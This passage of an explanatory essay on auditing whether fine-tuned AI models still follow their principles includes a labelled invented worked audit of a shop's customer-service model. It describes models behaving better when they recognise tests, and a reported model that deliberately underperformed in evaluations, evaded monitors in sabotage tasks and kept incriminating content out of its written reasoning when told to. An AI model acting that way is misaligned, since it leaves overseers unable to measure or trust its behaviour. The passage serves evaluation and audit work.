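If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every method that relies on its answers will underestimate drift. Suppose a model breaks a clause in 10 per cent of real cases, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and never breaks the clause in a test it recognises. Its measured failure rate is 2 per cent. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out this effect for the frontier models that almost never misbehaved in their evaluations of AI agents. Comparing internal activations can have the same problem, because they come from the same test prompts. GovAI suggests monitoring models in use as a partial remedy. Auditors can also build tests from real requests if they have permission to use them.

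Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may seem to show which principle the model applied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that this evidence has weakened. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and stresses that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

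The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging system relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. A stated reason is still a useful lead. An auditor can test it by changing the fact it mentions and seeing whether the answer changes.

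### A worked audit of one principle

In this invented example, a shop that sells camping equipment fine-tunes a model on pairs of customer-service answers. An auditor wants to know whether the model still follows the clause on imminent harm. Before the fine-tuning, the auditor wrote down that the clause is meant to get a person in danger the help most likely to keep them safe.

The auditor gives both versions of the model the same 100 emergencies. A judge model checks the answers against the clause's wording. A first-aid instructor then decides whether each answer would help, without knowing which version wrote it.

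| Check | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer complies with the wording | 60 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Answer would help the person | 90 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Gap between scores for practical help and referral | 1.0 (practical help wins 73%) | −0.5 (practical help wins 38%) |
| Model reports that it would explain CPR | 19 of 20 times | 19 of 20 times |
| Average activity of a "refer elsewhere" feature | 0.1 | 0.7 |

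The instructor judged the fine-tuned model's answers to be worse than the earlier version's, even though their wording had improved, because they often give a disclaimer and a helpline number but leave out the steps that matter in the first few minutes. Half the emergencies are obvious tests, and the other half are mentioned in passing in a message about an order. The fine-tuned model helps in 38 of the 50 obvious cases and 30 of the 50 others, while the earlier version helped in 45 of each. The fine-tuned model may behave better when it recognises a test, or it may just overlook emergencies in longer messages.

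To see what has replaced the principle, the auditor has both versions of the model choose between pairs of answers, one practical and one that refers the person elsewhere. Bradley–Terry scores computed from these choices are higher for practical answers in the original model and higher for referrals in the fine-tuned one. Inverse Constitutional AI, run on the shop's training data, produces the principle "choose the answer that sends the customer to another service", which matches the preference in 71 per cent of pairs kept out of the analysis. Referring customers elsewhere is sensible for warranty claims, but a few of the pairs concern injuries, and the preferred answer in those also does nothing more than refer the customer elsewhere.

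Asking the model doesn't help here, because both versions answer that they would explain CPR. Comparing their internal features is more useful. Before fine-tuning, the "refer elsewhere" feature was active mainly for warranty claims, and now it is also active in emergencies. Weakening it in the fine-tuned model raises the number of helpful answers from 68 to 84, which is good evidence that the feature causes much of the problem.

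The instructor preferred the earlier behaviour in blind judgments, and that behaviour also fits the recorded purpose better, so the change departs from the advice. The auditor asks the shop to correct the labels on the injury pairs and repeat the fine-tuning from the earlier version. The retrained model gives helpful answers to 89 of 100 new emergencies that were not used to find the fault. It also follows the clause's wording less often than the faulty version did, so the auditor recommends rewriting the clause to allow first-aid instructions.
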